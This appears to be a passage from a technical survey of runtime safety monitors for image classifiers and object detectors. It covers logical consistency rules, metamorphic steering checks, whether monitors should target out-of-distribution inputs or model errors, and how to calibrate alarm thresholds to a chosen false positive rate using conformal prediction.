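The outlier network in LogicOOD+ helped less on primates than on signs or fruit. It caught most of the OOD images, which allowed a stricter threshold for the continuous score, but misclassified normal images stayed rejected because adding a rule cannot reverse a rejection. At any threshold, the false positive rate is at least the share of normal images that break a rule. A better continuous score, such as the feature-based one that Kirchheim and colleagues suggest for fruit, would not lower this limit.

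### Giving each rule a weight

In 2025, Kirchheim and Ortmeier replaced the strict rules with a Markov logic network, a set of weighted logical rules. The outlier score from the rules is minus the sum of the weights of the rules that the image satisfies. Breaking the stop sign rule, for example, raises the score by about 4.89. They fitted the weights to normal images, so a rule that normal images often break should get little weight. A weight can also be negative, in which case breaking the rule lowers the score.

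The monitor then multiplies this score by p, the estimated share of normal images that an ordinary OOD detector scores at least as high as this image. Suppose the weights add up to 10 and the monitor raises an alarm above −1.

| Image | Score from the rules | p | Combined score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies every rule, looks typical | −10 | 0.60 | −6 | No |
| Breaks a rule with weight 5, looks typical | −5 | 0.60 | −3 | No |
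| Satisfies every rule, looks fairly unusual | −10 | 0.15 | −1.5 | No |
| Breaks a rule with weight 5, looks fairly unusual | −5 | 0.15 | −0.75 | Yes |

Strict rules would reject the second image. With weighted rules, a broken rule leads to an alarm only if the image is also unusual in other ways, so one mistake by a colour network is not enough to cause an alarm.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested this on traffic signs and on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces with labels such as "young" and "grey hair". For traffic signs, they also trained a version in which all the concept detectors shared most of one network, which saves memory and computation. The table again gives false positive rates at 95% recall. The ordinary detector here uses the average of the concept detectors' scores.

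| Rules | Traffic signs, separate networks | Traffic signs, shared network | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 3.28% | 43.09% |
| Strict | 0.48% | 60.01% | 76.55% |
| Weighted | 0.54% | 3.67% | 24.84% |

Weighting the rules made no clear difference on traffic signs with separate networks, where the rules have few exceptions and the networks rarely make mistakes. On faces, strict rules nearly doubled the false alarms, and weighted rules cut them by more than 40%.

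The comparison on faces puts strict rules at some disadvantage. Few strict rules about faces are obvious, so a search program tried 702 candidates and kept the five that most helped a trained detector. Under one of these rules everyone is young, and under another anyone wearing lipstick has grey hair. No engineer would reject every face that broke them. When no minimum improvement was required, the search kept 40 rules and overfitted.

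Automatically found rules can also cause more false alarms for some people than for others. One of the five rules is that anyone who is not male has no beard, so the detector would be more likely to flag a photograph of a bearded woman as an outlier. Kirchheim and Ortmeier warn that such rules could discriminate against minorities.

Strict rules were nearly useless with the shared network. Used alone, they rejected normal signs more often than OOD images, and their AUROC was 47.7%, slightly below chance. Kirchheim and Ortmeier had expected sharing to produce correlated errors, which make a wrong label more likely to come with a matching wrong colour and shape. The weighted version avoided most of the drop in performance but did no better than having no rules. Consistency rules of this kind seem to need separate networks, which take more computation to run.

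Without outliers in training, the best result on faces came from adding weighted rules to the Mahalanobis distance, which lowered the false positive rate from 17.8% to 14.2%. If 1% of images were OOD, precision would still be only about 6%, even though the OOD images in the test showed rooms, plants, random noise and other things that look nothing like a face. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) takes a related approach, applying logical rules to sets of possible answers instead of a single answer.

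### A detected person should have body parts

The same idea works for object detectors, where a rule can check an object against its parts. In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) trained one network to find people and another to find eight kinds of body part, such as heads, hands and feet. Their monitor applies two rules. If a detected person's box doesn't sufficiently overlap any detected body part, the monitor warns that the person may not exist. If a detected body part lies outside every person's box, it warns that the first network may have missed someone.

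The positive cases here are images in which the person detector made the relevant error, whether or not the image is OOD. The table shows the 2023 results for three types of detector on 11,691 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The false positive rates and the last column are calculated from the published counts.

| Rule and detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Precision at a 1% base rate |
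|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person without parts, FCOS | 20.6% | 1.1% | 72% | 15% |
| Person without parts, YOLOX | 17.4% | 0.9% | 58% | 16% |
| Person without parts, Cascade R-CNN | 9.3% | 0.8% | 56% | 11% |
| Part without a person, FCOS | 43.7% | 6.3% | 77% | 7% |
| Part without a person, YOLOX | 39.8% | 2.7% | 85% | 13% |
| Part without a person, Cascade R-CNN | 42.3% | 5.6% | 79% | 7% |

With every detector, the rule for missed people has higher published precision than the rule for false detections, but only because missed people were more common. They occurred in 28% to 33% of the images, while false detections occurred in 7% to 13%. At equal base rates, the rule for false detections would be more precise. A stronger person detector would miss fewer people, which would lower the precision of the missed-person rule unless the rule also raised fewer false alarms.

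Detecting body parts can reveal people whom another person detector would also miss, because a hand or a foot may be visible when most of the body is hidden. Two networks trained for the same task tend to overlook the same people. When Schwaiger and colleagues used another person detector for the check, it caught only 3% to 20% of the images with missed people, at a precision of 85% to 87%.

The rule for false detections is much less useful. Schwaiger and colleagues also counted individual people, subtracting the number of real people the rule would discard from the number of false detections it would remove. With separate networks, the difference was only slightly above zero in most tests, and in one test the rule discarded more real people than false detections.

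Training a single network on people and body parts together reduced the number of images with false detections by 36% to 46%. The rule then caught only 2% to 6% of those that remained, presumably because a network that wrongly detects a person tends to detect body parts there too, so the two outputs rarely disagree. The shared network could still find a hand on a person it had missed, and for missed people it worked better than separate networks, with a recall of 45% to 52% and a precision of 81% to 85%.

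### Steering should reverse when the image is mirrored

A monitor can also check whether a network's predictions for an image and an altered copy are consistent. For example, mirroring the view from a car's central camera should reverse the sign of the correct steering angle. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) uses this relation and four others to monitor networks that keep a vehicle in its lane. The other four require the steering to stay nearly the same when the monitor slightly darkens the image, changes its colours, adds noise or blurs it.

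For each frame, MarMot transforms the image, runs the driving network a second time and measures the difference between the expected and actual steering. It then combines the last ten differences, giving the most recent one the greatest weight, so that a single odd frame is less likely to trigger an alarm. The alarm threshold is 10% above the highest value recorded in seven normal laps.

The 2023 tests used a small wheeled robot following a track marked with coloured tape. In some runs, an image filter, a change in the surroundings or a fault introduced while training the network made the robot leave the track. In others, the same kinds of problems were milder and the robot completed its lap. The table shows how often the mirror test raised at least one alarm during a run.

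| Problem | Left the track, circuit 1 | Left the track, circuit 2 | Stayed on, circuit 1 | Stayed on, circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 9% |
| Image filter | 35% | 65% | 50% | 8% |
| Changed surroundings | 44% | 56% | 22% | 44% |
| Faulty network | 100% | 100% | 53% | 23% |

The first two columns show recall, and the last two show false positive rates if the aim is to predict failure. The mirror test raised three false alarms in 35 normal laps of circuit 2, which the paper gives as 10%. Those laps lasted about 14 minutes in total, so the rate was roughly 13 false alarms an hour.

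Ayerdi and colleagues calculated precision using false alarms from the normal laps only. On circuit 2, precision was 92% for image filters and 62% for changed surroundings, with the same three false alarms included in both calculations. The figures differ mainly because 52 runs failed with filters and only nine failed with changed surroundings.

Neither figure includes the alarms on harmless problems. On circuit 1, the mirror test raised an alarm in half the runs that the robot completed with a mild filter, but in only about a third of the runs in which a stronger filter drove it off the track. This may be partly because the monitor had little time to react, since the robot left the track within about seven seconds, on average, after a strong filter started.

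The other four tests raised no false alarms on normal laps and caught 77% to 83% of the runs with faulty networks, but only 4% to 33% of the runs with filters. In nearly every case, they also raised fewer alarms on harmless problems than the mirror test did.

A false alarm can also occur when the network handles the original image correctly but fails on the transformed one. Ayerdi and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that a large difference between the two predictions still indicates uncertainty if the network should be able to handle the transformed image. They checked whether the networks could handle the transformed images by inspecting the images and letting the networks drive with them.

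In a driving simulator, the best check depended on the cause of the failure. The mirror test caught 54% of failures in bad weather and 43% of those caused by faulty networks, with false alarms in 20% of the normal test segments. The colour test caught 17% of the weather failures and 88% of the network failures, with the same false alarm rate. An autoencoder, which reconstructs each image and flags large errors as a sign of unfamiliarity, caught 100% and 79% respectively, with false alarms in 17% of the segments. The normal segments came from the recording used to train the driving network, so these false alarm rates may all be too low.

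## Whether an alarm on a correct prediction is false

In the robot tests of the mirror check, many alarms came in runs where a mild filter or a changed background did not hurt the robot's performance. Those alarms are false if the monitor is meant to predict failure, but correct if it is meant to detect unusual images. Researchers disagree about which a monitor should do.

### The same alarms scored against both targets

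*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) scored every alarm on whether it detected OOD data and, separately, on whether it prevented an error by the monitored model.

| Input | Prediction | Alarm, if the target is OOD input | Alarm, if the target is model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Right | False | False |
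| In-distribution | Wrong | False | Correct |
| OOD, known class | Right | Correct | False |
| OOD, known class | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| OOD, new class | Always wrong | Correct | Correct |

Figures from Guérin and colleagues show how much the target matters. In 2022, their CIFAR-10 classifier got 93.7% of the ordinary test images right, and 80.4% after they doubled the brightness. Suppose a monitor processes 1,000 images of each kind and raises an alarm on every brightened image and no others.

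| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original image, no alarm | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened image, alarm | 804 | 196 |

If brightened images count as OOD, this is a perfect OOD detector. Judged by the model's errors, it is a poor monitor.

| Target | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD input | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
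| Model error | 196 | 804 | 63 | 75.7% | 46.2% | 19.6% |

A monitor that raised an alarm on exactly the 259 wrong predictions would have a recall of only 19.6% as an OOD detector. The choice of target also affects results for logical rules. Nearly half of the normal primate images that LogicOOD's rules rejected had the wrong species label, so those alarms would be correct if the target were model error.

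### How many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect model errors and that OOD detection is only a substitute for this. Their perfect monitor accepts every input in the model's scope, D_f = {x | f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's prediction and Ω(x) is the correct answer, and raises an alarm on all others. A perfect OOD detector accepts every in-distribution input, whether or not the model gets it right.

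To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector using the known labels of their test sets. They trained DenseNet and ResNet networks on three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers) and paired each dataset with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or resolution, and three with adversarial attacks. This gave 54 scenarios.

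For new classes, the perfect OOD detector had a precision of 100%, since the model cannot be right about them. Its median recall was below 93% because the model also made mistakes on normal images, which the detector does not flag. For altered images and adversarial attacks, recall was even lower, and precision dropped considerably because the models classified many of those images correctly.

The size of both effects follows from the model's error rates. Call them e_in for in-distribution inputs and e_out for OOD inputs, and let π be the share of inputs that are OOD. A perfect OOD detector then has

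precision = e_out

recall = πe_out / (πe_out + (1 − π)e_in)

The table applies these formulas to the published accuracies of the CIFAR-10 classifier. The settings in the 54 scenarios include a brightness factor of three.

| OOD inputs | Model's accuracy on them | Precision | Recall, half of inputs OOD | Recall, 1% of inputs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 2 | 80.4% | 19.6% | 75.7% | 3.0% |
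| Brightness × 3 | 55.2% | 44.8% | 87.7% | 6.7% |
| Brightness × 4 | 37.9% | 62.1% | 90.8% | 9.1% |
| New classes | 0% | 100% | 94.1% | 13.8% |

The values in the last column are much worse than the benchmark results suggest. When OOD inputs are rare, most of the model's errors occur on ordinary images, where a perfect OOD detector never raises an alarm. For the same reason, the detector's precision doesn't depend on the base rate of OOD inputs, even though precision usually does.

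The brightness series also shows how arbitrary the OOD label can be. Guérin and colleagues see no obvious factor at which a brightened image stops being in-distribution. For one benchmark, two people labeled OOD images and only those on which they agreed were kept, but images that people find difficult are not necessarily difficult for a network. A cutoff on the model's accuracy would remove the ambiguity, but like the safety levels in the speed-limit experiment, it would classify sets of images rather than single ones.

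### Choosing and fitting a monitor for errors

Which monitor looks best can also depend on whether the target is model errors or OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on all 54 scenarios. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for model errors but did not stand out for OOD inputs. It has no threshold, but every other monitor used the threshold that gave the best F1, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well an engineer could set thresholds in advance.

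If the target is model error, misclassified training images are also poor examples of normal behaviour. The CIFAR-10 classifier got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, but these images often lay far from the rest of their class in a two-dimensional projection of their activations. A box that includes them therefore has to be much larger.

Henzinger et al. and Cheng et al. had already left such images out of their monitors, and Guérin et al. measured the effect with a box monitor without clusters. Averaged over the 54 scenarios, leaving the images out raised recall for model errors from 75% to 77%. Precision stayed at 68% after rounding, though a statistical test detected a small loss as well as the gain in recall. As expected, the tighter boxes catch more errors but also reject a few more correct predictions. The method is therefore an easy way to reduce misses, but it does not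 reduce false alarms.

### Three monitors that made a classifier worse

The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues tested an autoencoder on the image, a box monitor on the activations and ODIN on the output. The monitored network was LeNet, a small classifier with about 100,000 parameters, and the benchmark used 79 test sets. For new classes, the table gives recall first and the false positive rate second, with OOD input as the positive class.

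| Known images / new images | Autoencoder | Box monitor | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs / Belgian signs | 51% / 50% | 90% / 61% | 100% / 99% |
| CIFAR-10 / German signs | 66% / 63% | 84% / 72% | 90% / 61% |
| German signs / CIFAR-10 | 63% / 56% | 91% / 79% | 98% / 100% |

If 1% of inputs were from new classes, no monitor in the table would have a precision above 1.5%. These figures are rough. In the last row, the published precisions imply that about 80% of the images were OOD for two of the monitors and 17% for ODIN. The scoring also treats all Belgian signs as new, although a Belgian stop sign looks like a German one and the classifier may well classify it correctly.

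The published rates for altered images are probably reversed. On CIFAR-10 with snow, fog or rotation, the box monitor's recall and false positive rate are both 100%, which means it raised an alarm on every image. Its precision should then equal the share of altered images, which made up most of each test set, but the published value is 14%. That is close to the share of unaltered images, so Ferreira and colleagues may have counted those as the positive class. Whichever class they counted as positive, the monitor could not tell altered images from originals.

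A separate test measured how the monitors affected the whole system on normal images, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a system that is always right, 0 for random answers and −1 for one that is always wrong. On German signs, LeNet alone scored 0.96, and adding a monitor lowered this to between 0.50 and 0.64. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. So on normal images, the monitors did more harm by cancelling correct predictions than good by stopping wrong ones.

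### Learning from the model's own mistakes

*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) tries to reduce such false alarms by aiming at model errors from the start. Most activation monitors learn only what normal activations look like. SENA also uses the activations of misclassified training images to decide how far from normal is too far. It builds a separate monitor for each class:

1. Run the training images of the class through the model and separate those it classified correctly from those it got wrong.
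2. Estimate how densely the activations of the correct images are packed, and keep the 10% in the densest regions as representatives.
3. Calculate the distances between representatives, and the distances from representatives to the misclassified images.
4. Find the range where these two sets of distances overlap, and set the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of all distances in that range.

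At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if the new image's average distance to the representatives of the predicted class exceeds the threshold. Suppose the distances between representatives are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and those to misclassified images are 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 6. The two sets overlap from 2.5 to 5, and the distances strictly between those ends are 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The threshold is the mean of these four distances, 3.75, plus their standard deviation, 0.56, which gives 4.31. Setting the threshold this way requires no tuning and no OOD images.

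The threshold comes from the wrong kind of mistake. For the class "cat", step 1 collects cats that the model classified as something else. At run time, the cat monitor only receives images that the model has classified as cats, so it has to catch dogs and other things misclassified as cats.

Ferreira and colleagues ran 38 tests in 2023, counting an alarm as correct only if the prediction was wrong. They set every threshold from training data alone, which is harder than picking the best threshold on the test set but closer to real use. The table gives the average MCC of each monitor's alarms, calculated from the individual results. For comparison, the perfect OOD detector in the brightness example has an MCC of 0.20 when scored the same way.

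| Tests | Box monitor | Softmax | Largest raw output | Energy (combines all raw outputs) | SENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes (16) | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Altered images (16) | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Adversarial attacks (6) | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

SENA did not solve the problem it was designed for. On altered images, where a monitor aimed at errors should have the greatest advantage, it did worse than the box monitor in 11 of the 16 tests, and both rejected many correct predictions. The three output scores raised fewer false alarms on those images but missed many errors. The two monitors probably rejected so many correct predictions because blur or strong contrast moves the activations away from those of the training images even when the prediction is correct, so distance alone cannot separate harmless changes from harmful ones.

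### Comparing a detector's features with a foundation model's

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trains a monitor directly on the failures of YOLOv8, an object detector, to predict when the detector will miss a person. The monitor receives a second representation of the image from DINO, a foundation model that learned general visual features from unlabelled images.

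The monitor combines YOLOv8's internal features for small, medium and large objects, then lets them draw on DINO's description of the whole image. Two small networks convert the combined features and DINO's description into lists of 64 numbers, e₁ and e₂. The monitor compares them by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = e₁ · e₂ / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

Training raises the similarity for images in which YOLOv8 detected every person and lowers it for images in which it missed someone. The monitor accepts an image only if the similarity is above 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost always have a similarity near zero, so an input that makes either network output an essentially random list should raise an alarm by default.

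Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on held-out MS-COCO photographs, then used the same threshold on six new domains: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. Their main measure, "person recall", is YOLOv8's recall on the images the monitor accepts, not the monitor's own recall. The AUROC in the last two columns does measure the monitor's performance, with images containing a missed person as the positive class.

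| Monitor | Person recall, MS-COCO | Person recall, bad weather | Person recall, six new domains | AUROC, MS-COCO | AUROC, six new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% | – | – |
| GRAM | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| KNN | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% | 54.3% | 68.9% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% | 53.3% | 66.2% |
| Knowledge-guided monitor | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% | 92.9% | 80.3% |

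On ordinary photographs, the OOD detectors were barely better than chance, as Guérin and colleagues' argument implies, because YOLOv8 misses people even in normal images. The knowledge-guided monitor did far better. It raised person recall from 64.3% to 84.5%, so the images it rejected must have contained at least 67% of the people YOLOv8 missed.

The comparison favours the new monitor because it was trained on examples of failure and the OOD detectors were not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained on labelled examples tend to do better, provided the examples are accurate and cover the distribution well. A classifier trained on the same failure labels but with only DINO's features reached a person recall of 69.1% on MS-COCO. Another version, which used both sets of features but replaced the angle with an ordinary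 trained classifier, reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the two sets of features with failure labels, and little came from the angle.

The advantage also shrinks outside familiar images. On sketches, person recall was 34.1% with ViM and 29.5% with the new monitor, and KNN was slightly ahead on handmade objects. The paper's conclusion gives recall as about 85% in both familiar and new domains, but its results show 34.2% in the new ones, where YOLOv8 missed about two in three people even in accepted images. The 5% false positive rate may not hold in those domains either, because Zimmermann and colleagues did not reset the threshold. Running DINO alongside YOLOv8 also adds considerable computing time.

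### The case for rejecting correct predictions

The two targets differ on wrong predictions on normal inputs and correct predictions on OOD inputs. Few engineers would object to an alarm on an ordinary speed limit sign that the model had misread, so the dispute is mainly about correct predictions on OOD inputs. These account for 804 alarms in the brightness example. If those alarms counted as true positives and the monitor also had to catch errors on normal images, the perfect OOD detector's precision would rise from 19.6% to 100% and its recall would rise to 94.1%.

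One reason not to count an alarm on a correct prediction as false is that nobody can check the prediction while the system is running. At a brightness factor of four, the CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 37.9% of images. An alarm on any of those images is false if alarms are scored by model error. But an engineer who cannot tell them from the other 62.1% would want to reject all the images. A monitor that could always tell right answers from wrong ones would have to be very good. If the model chooses between two classes, such a monitor would make it a perfect classifier, because reversing every rejected answer would make that answer right.

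Certification is another reason an alarm on a correct prediction may not be false. Testing supports a claim about error rates only under the conditions tested. If a model makes no errors on 300 independent daylight images, an assessor can be 95% confident that its error rate in daylight is below about 1%. The test provides no such limit for fog, and one correct answer in fog hardly changes that. The runway monitor with four image limits rejected 15% of test images although the runway detector had been right. Those rejections are false alarms if the monitor is meant to detect model errors, but a certifier who had approved the detector only within those limits could regard them all as correct.

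A model can also make a correct prediction from the wrong evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) builds on guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which distinguishes monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. The paper proposes discarding a prediction if the internal features on which the model normally relies are absent, even if the image looks valid and the model's confidence is high. It calls such inputs out-of-model-scope, but Guérin and colleagues define every input with a correct prediction as within scope.

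But every rejected correct prediction makes the system less available, and the fallback may carry its own risks. If a rule rejects all fog, training the model to handle fog also doesn't reduce the rejections. Dario and colleagues offer a partial compromise by defining scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate or safe. This suits tasks such as locating a runway, where a slightly wrong answer can still be good enough, but someone has to decide what is acceptable. It also makes sense to treat a correct prediction in fog differently once the model has passed enough tests in fog, because the certifier objects only to the lack of evidence.

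### Whether OOD detectors detect OOD inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) agree that detectors should target OOD inputs, but argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that existing methods don't test whether an input comes from a different distribution. A detector based on a classifier's features instead tests whether the input's features are far from those seen in training, and one based on its outputs tests whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign.

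Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, little better than chance.

Detectors that rely on a classifier's outputs both raise false alarms and miss unfamiliar inputs. A normal photograph that contains objects from several known classes makes the classifier unsure, which causes false alarms. The AUROC for distinguishing such photographs from unfamiliar objects was only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures made a classifier trained on ImageNet as confident as normal images did. Across 14 models, output-based scores had an average recall below 40% at a false positive rate of 5%. If 1% of inputs are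 out-of-distribution, precision is then at most 7.5%.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the failure better scoring could fix by training a linear classifier on features from both normal and OOD images, though a real detector would not have the OOD images. Even with features from the largest model they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on unfamiliar objects similar to the known ones. They call this error irreducible, which may be too strong, since a classifier with curved boundaries might separate features that a linear one cannot.

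Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so an engineer could not choose them in advance. Training the classifier to be unsure about example outliers helped it detect most new classes, but lowered its accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.

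Li and colleagues conclude that engineers should decide whether they want a model to cope with a change or detect it. When images are noisy or come from a different hospital's scanner, Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that still gives the right answer. Their position on such inputs is close to that of Guérin and colleagues, although they start from the opposite target.

Faulty test data can also cause poor results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's OOD set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, far worse than chance, to 0.911. The paper treats the benchmarks that Li and colleagues used as clean, so this flaw does not explain their results. On other tests, it also found a gap between ordinary detectors and one with access to OOD data, which supports their argument.

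Li and colleagues' criticism applies directly to box monitors and other activation rules, which can only use features that the monitored model has learned. A rule about colour or shape adds knowledge from outside the model, so it can reject a blue stop sign even if the classifier does not use colour. But the rule still depends on concept detectors, and detectors trained only on normal signs may be as confident about an unfamiliar object as the classifier is.

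## Setting thresholds to a chosen false alarm rate

An engineer has to choose the value at which each rule raises an alarm, whether the monitor is meant to catch OOD inputs or model errors. The engineer can set the false positive rate using only normal images, meaning those the monitor should accept. Setting recall also requires examples of inputs to reject, and the inputs that appear later may be quite different from those examples.

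### A quantile of normal images

The usual method starts with normal images that were not used to train the model or build the rule. The engineer computes the rule's value for each image, sorts the values and puts the threshold at a high quantile. With 1,000 images and a target false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest value, which 50 images exceed. If low values are suspicious, as in a minimum-brightness rule, the threshold goes at a low quantile. A rule with both a lower and an upper limit has to divide the 5% between them.

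Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, describe setting thresholds to a chosen false alarm rate and use separate sets of normal images to calibrate detectors, compare them and run the final test. The separation matters because a box monitor, for example, would show a false positive rate of zero if tested on the images that defined its boxes. An engineer who widens the boxes to hold 95% of normal images, as in BAM, should therefore use images that did not define the boxes.

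### The conformal correction

A plain quantile is slightly too low when there are few images. Conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranks, corrects this. For n calibration scores and a target false positive rate α, the threshold is the

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm when a new score is higher.

Suppose an engineer has blur scores for 19 normal images and wants a false alarm rate of 10%. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If the three highest scores are 0.61, 0.66 and 0.74, the threshold is 0.66. A new normal image's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among the old scores. Only the top two positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%. If the engineer had taken 90% of 19 and rounded to 17, the threshold would be the 17th score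 and the false alarm rate would be 15%.

A finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 images, where α is the chosen false alarm rate. That is nine images for a rate of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With eight images and a 10% rate, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) adds infinity to the list of scores, so a monitor with too little data has an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

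The calculation assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. Independent images from one unchanging distribution meet this condition. The scores need not follow a normal distribution, and the rule need not be good at detecting out-of-distribution images. A rule that measured something irrelevant would have the same false positive rate, but its recall would also be about α.

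The method also works for several rules at once. For each rule, the engineer computes a conformal p-value by counting the calibration images that score at least as high as the new image, adding one, and dividing by n + 1. With four rules and a target overall false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor can raise an alarm when any p-value is at most 0.25%. The overall rate then stays at or below 1% however the rules are correlated, but if the same images often break several rules, recall is lower than it needs to be.

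### One calibration set can be unlucky

The conformal guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, while an engineer has only one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain that the actual false positive rate varies from set to set and follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. They checked this on photographs of house numbers with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, and the measured rates closely matched the theory. (Their printed formula for the p-value has its inequality the wrong way round.)

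The table applies the distribution to a target false alarm rate of 1%. One calibration set in 20 gives an actual rate above the value in the last column.

| Calibration images | Threshold | Average false positive rate | Exceeded by one set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest score | 1% | 3.0% |
| 999 | 10th highest score | 1% | 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100th highest score | 1% | 1.2% |

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the same distribution to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below the target with a stated probability. With 999 images, a target of 1% and 95% confidence, the threshold moves from the 10th highest score to the 5th, and the average false alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.5%. In the earlier bell-curve example, where OOD frames score 3.29 higher on average than normal ones, this drop lowers recall from 83% to 76%.

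### How many images a low rate takes

Measuring a false alarm rate near 0.1% precisely takes about 100,000 images, but showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes far fewer. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms in n independent images would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 images. Seeing no false alarms in 3,000 images therefore supports a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The same claim requires about 4,700 images if there is one false alarm, and about 6,300 if there are two.

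A monitor can meet the limit and still fail this test. With a true false alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of processing 3,000 images without a false alarm. An engineer who keeps loosening the threshold and retesting on the same images until none raises an alarm has not shown that the monitor meets the limit, because those images were used to set the threshold.

At ten frames a second, 3,000 frames cover only five minutes of video and are equivalent to far fewer independent images. Suppose they come from 30 scenes of 100 frames each, and alarms within a scene have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction for clustered samples divides 3,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5, which gives an effective sample size of about 59 frames.

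Counting scenes is safer. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, does the equivalent by calibrating on whole episodes. It scores each successful episode by its largest deviation from normal and sets its threshold at a quantile of those scores. The paper calls the resulting error rate approximate because the method omits the conformal correction. An engineer who did the same for a camera would need 3,000 scenes without a false alarm to claim that fewer than one scene in 1,000 contains one.

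### Three goals for the threshold

Each threshold corresponds to one point on the monitor's ROC curve, and the best point depends on the goal. The goal may be to maximize the F-measure, to minimize the expected loss from errors, or to maximize recall while keeping the false positive rate below a cap. The last of these leads to the quantile method.

For the third goal, let q be the probability that the monitor should reject an input, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If a correct alarm costs nothing, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_F, and accepting the input has an expected cost of qC_M. An alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

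q > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability that a frame is OOD is above about 1%. The table compares the goals on the bell-curve example, which has 10,000 frames, 1% of them OOD.

| Goal | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 2.85 | 0.2% | 67% | 22 | 76% |
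| Highest recall, false positive rate at most 1% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 83% | 99 | 46% |
| Lowest cost, a miss costs 10 false alarms | 2.34 | 1.0% | 83% | 95 | 47% |
| Lowest cost, a miss costs 100 false alarms | 1.64 | 5.0% | 95% | 498 | 16% |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold with the best F1 does more than three times as much harm as the last one in the table. So a monitor can have low precision and still be set correctly. Tuning F1 on equal numbers of normal and OOD frames would put the threshold near 1.6, where F1 is only about 0.26 when 1% of frames are OOD.

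The cost rule is the hardest to apply because it needs a believable value for q. Estimating q requires the base rate in operation and the distribution of scores for OOD inputs, and engineers seldom know either. They can set a threshold that caps the false alarm rate using only normal images.

### Why recall does not carry over to new kinds of input

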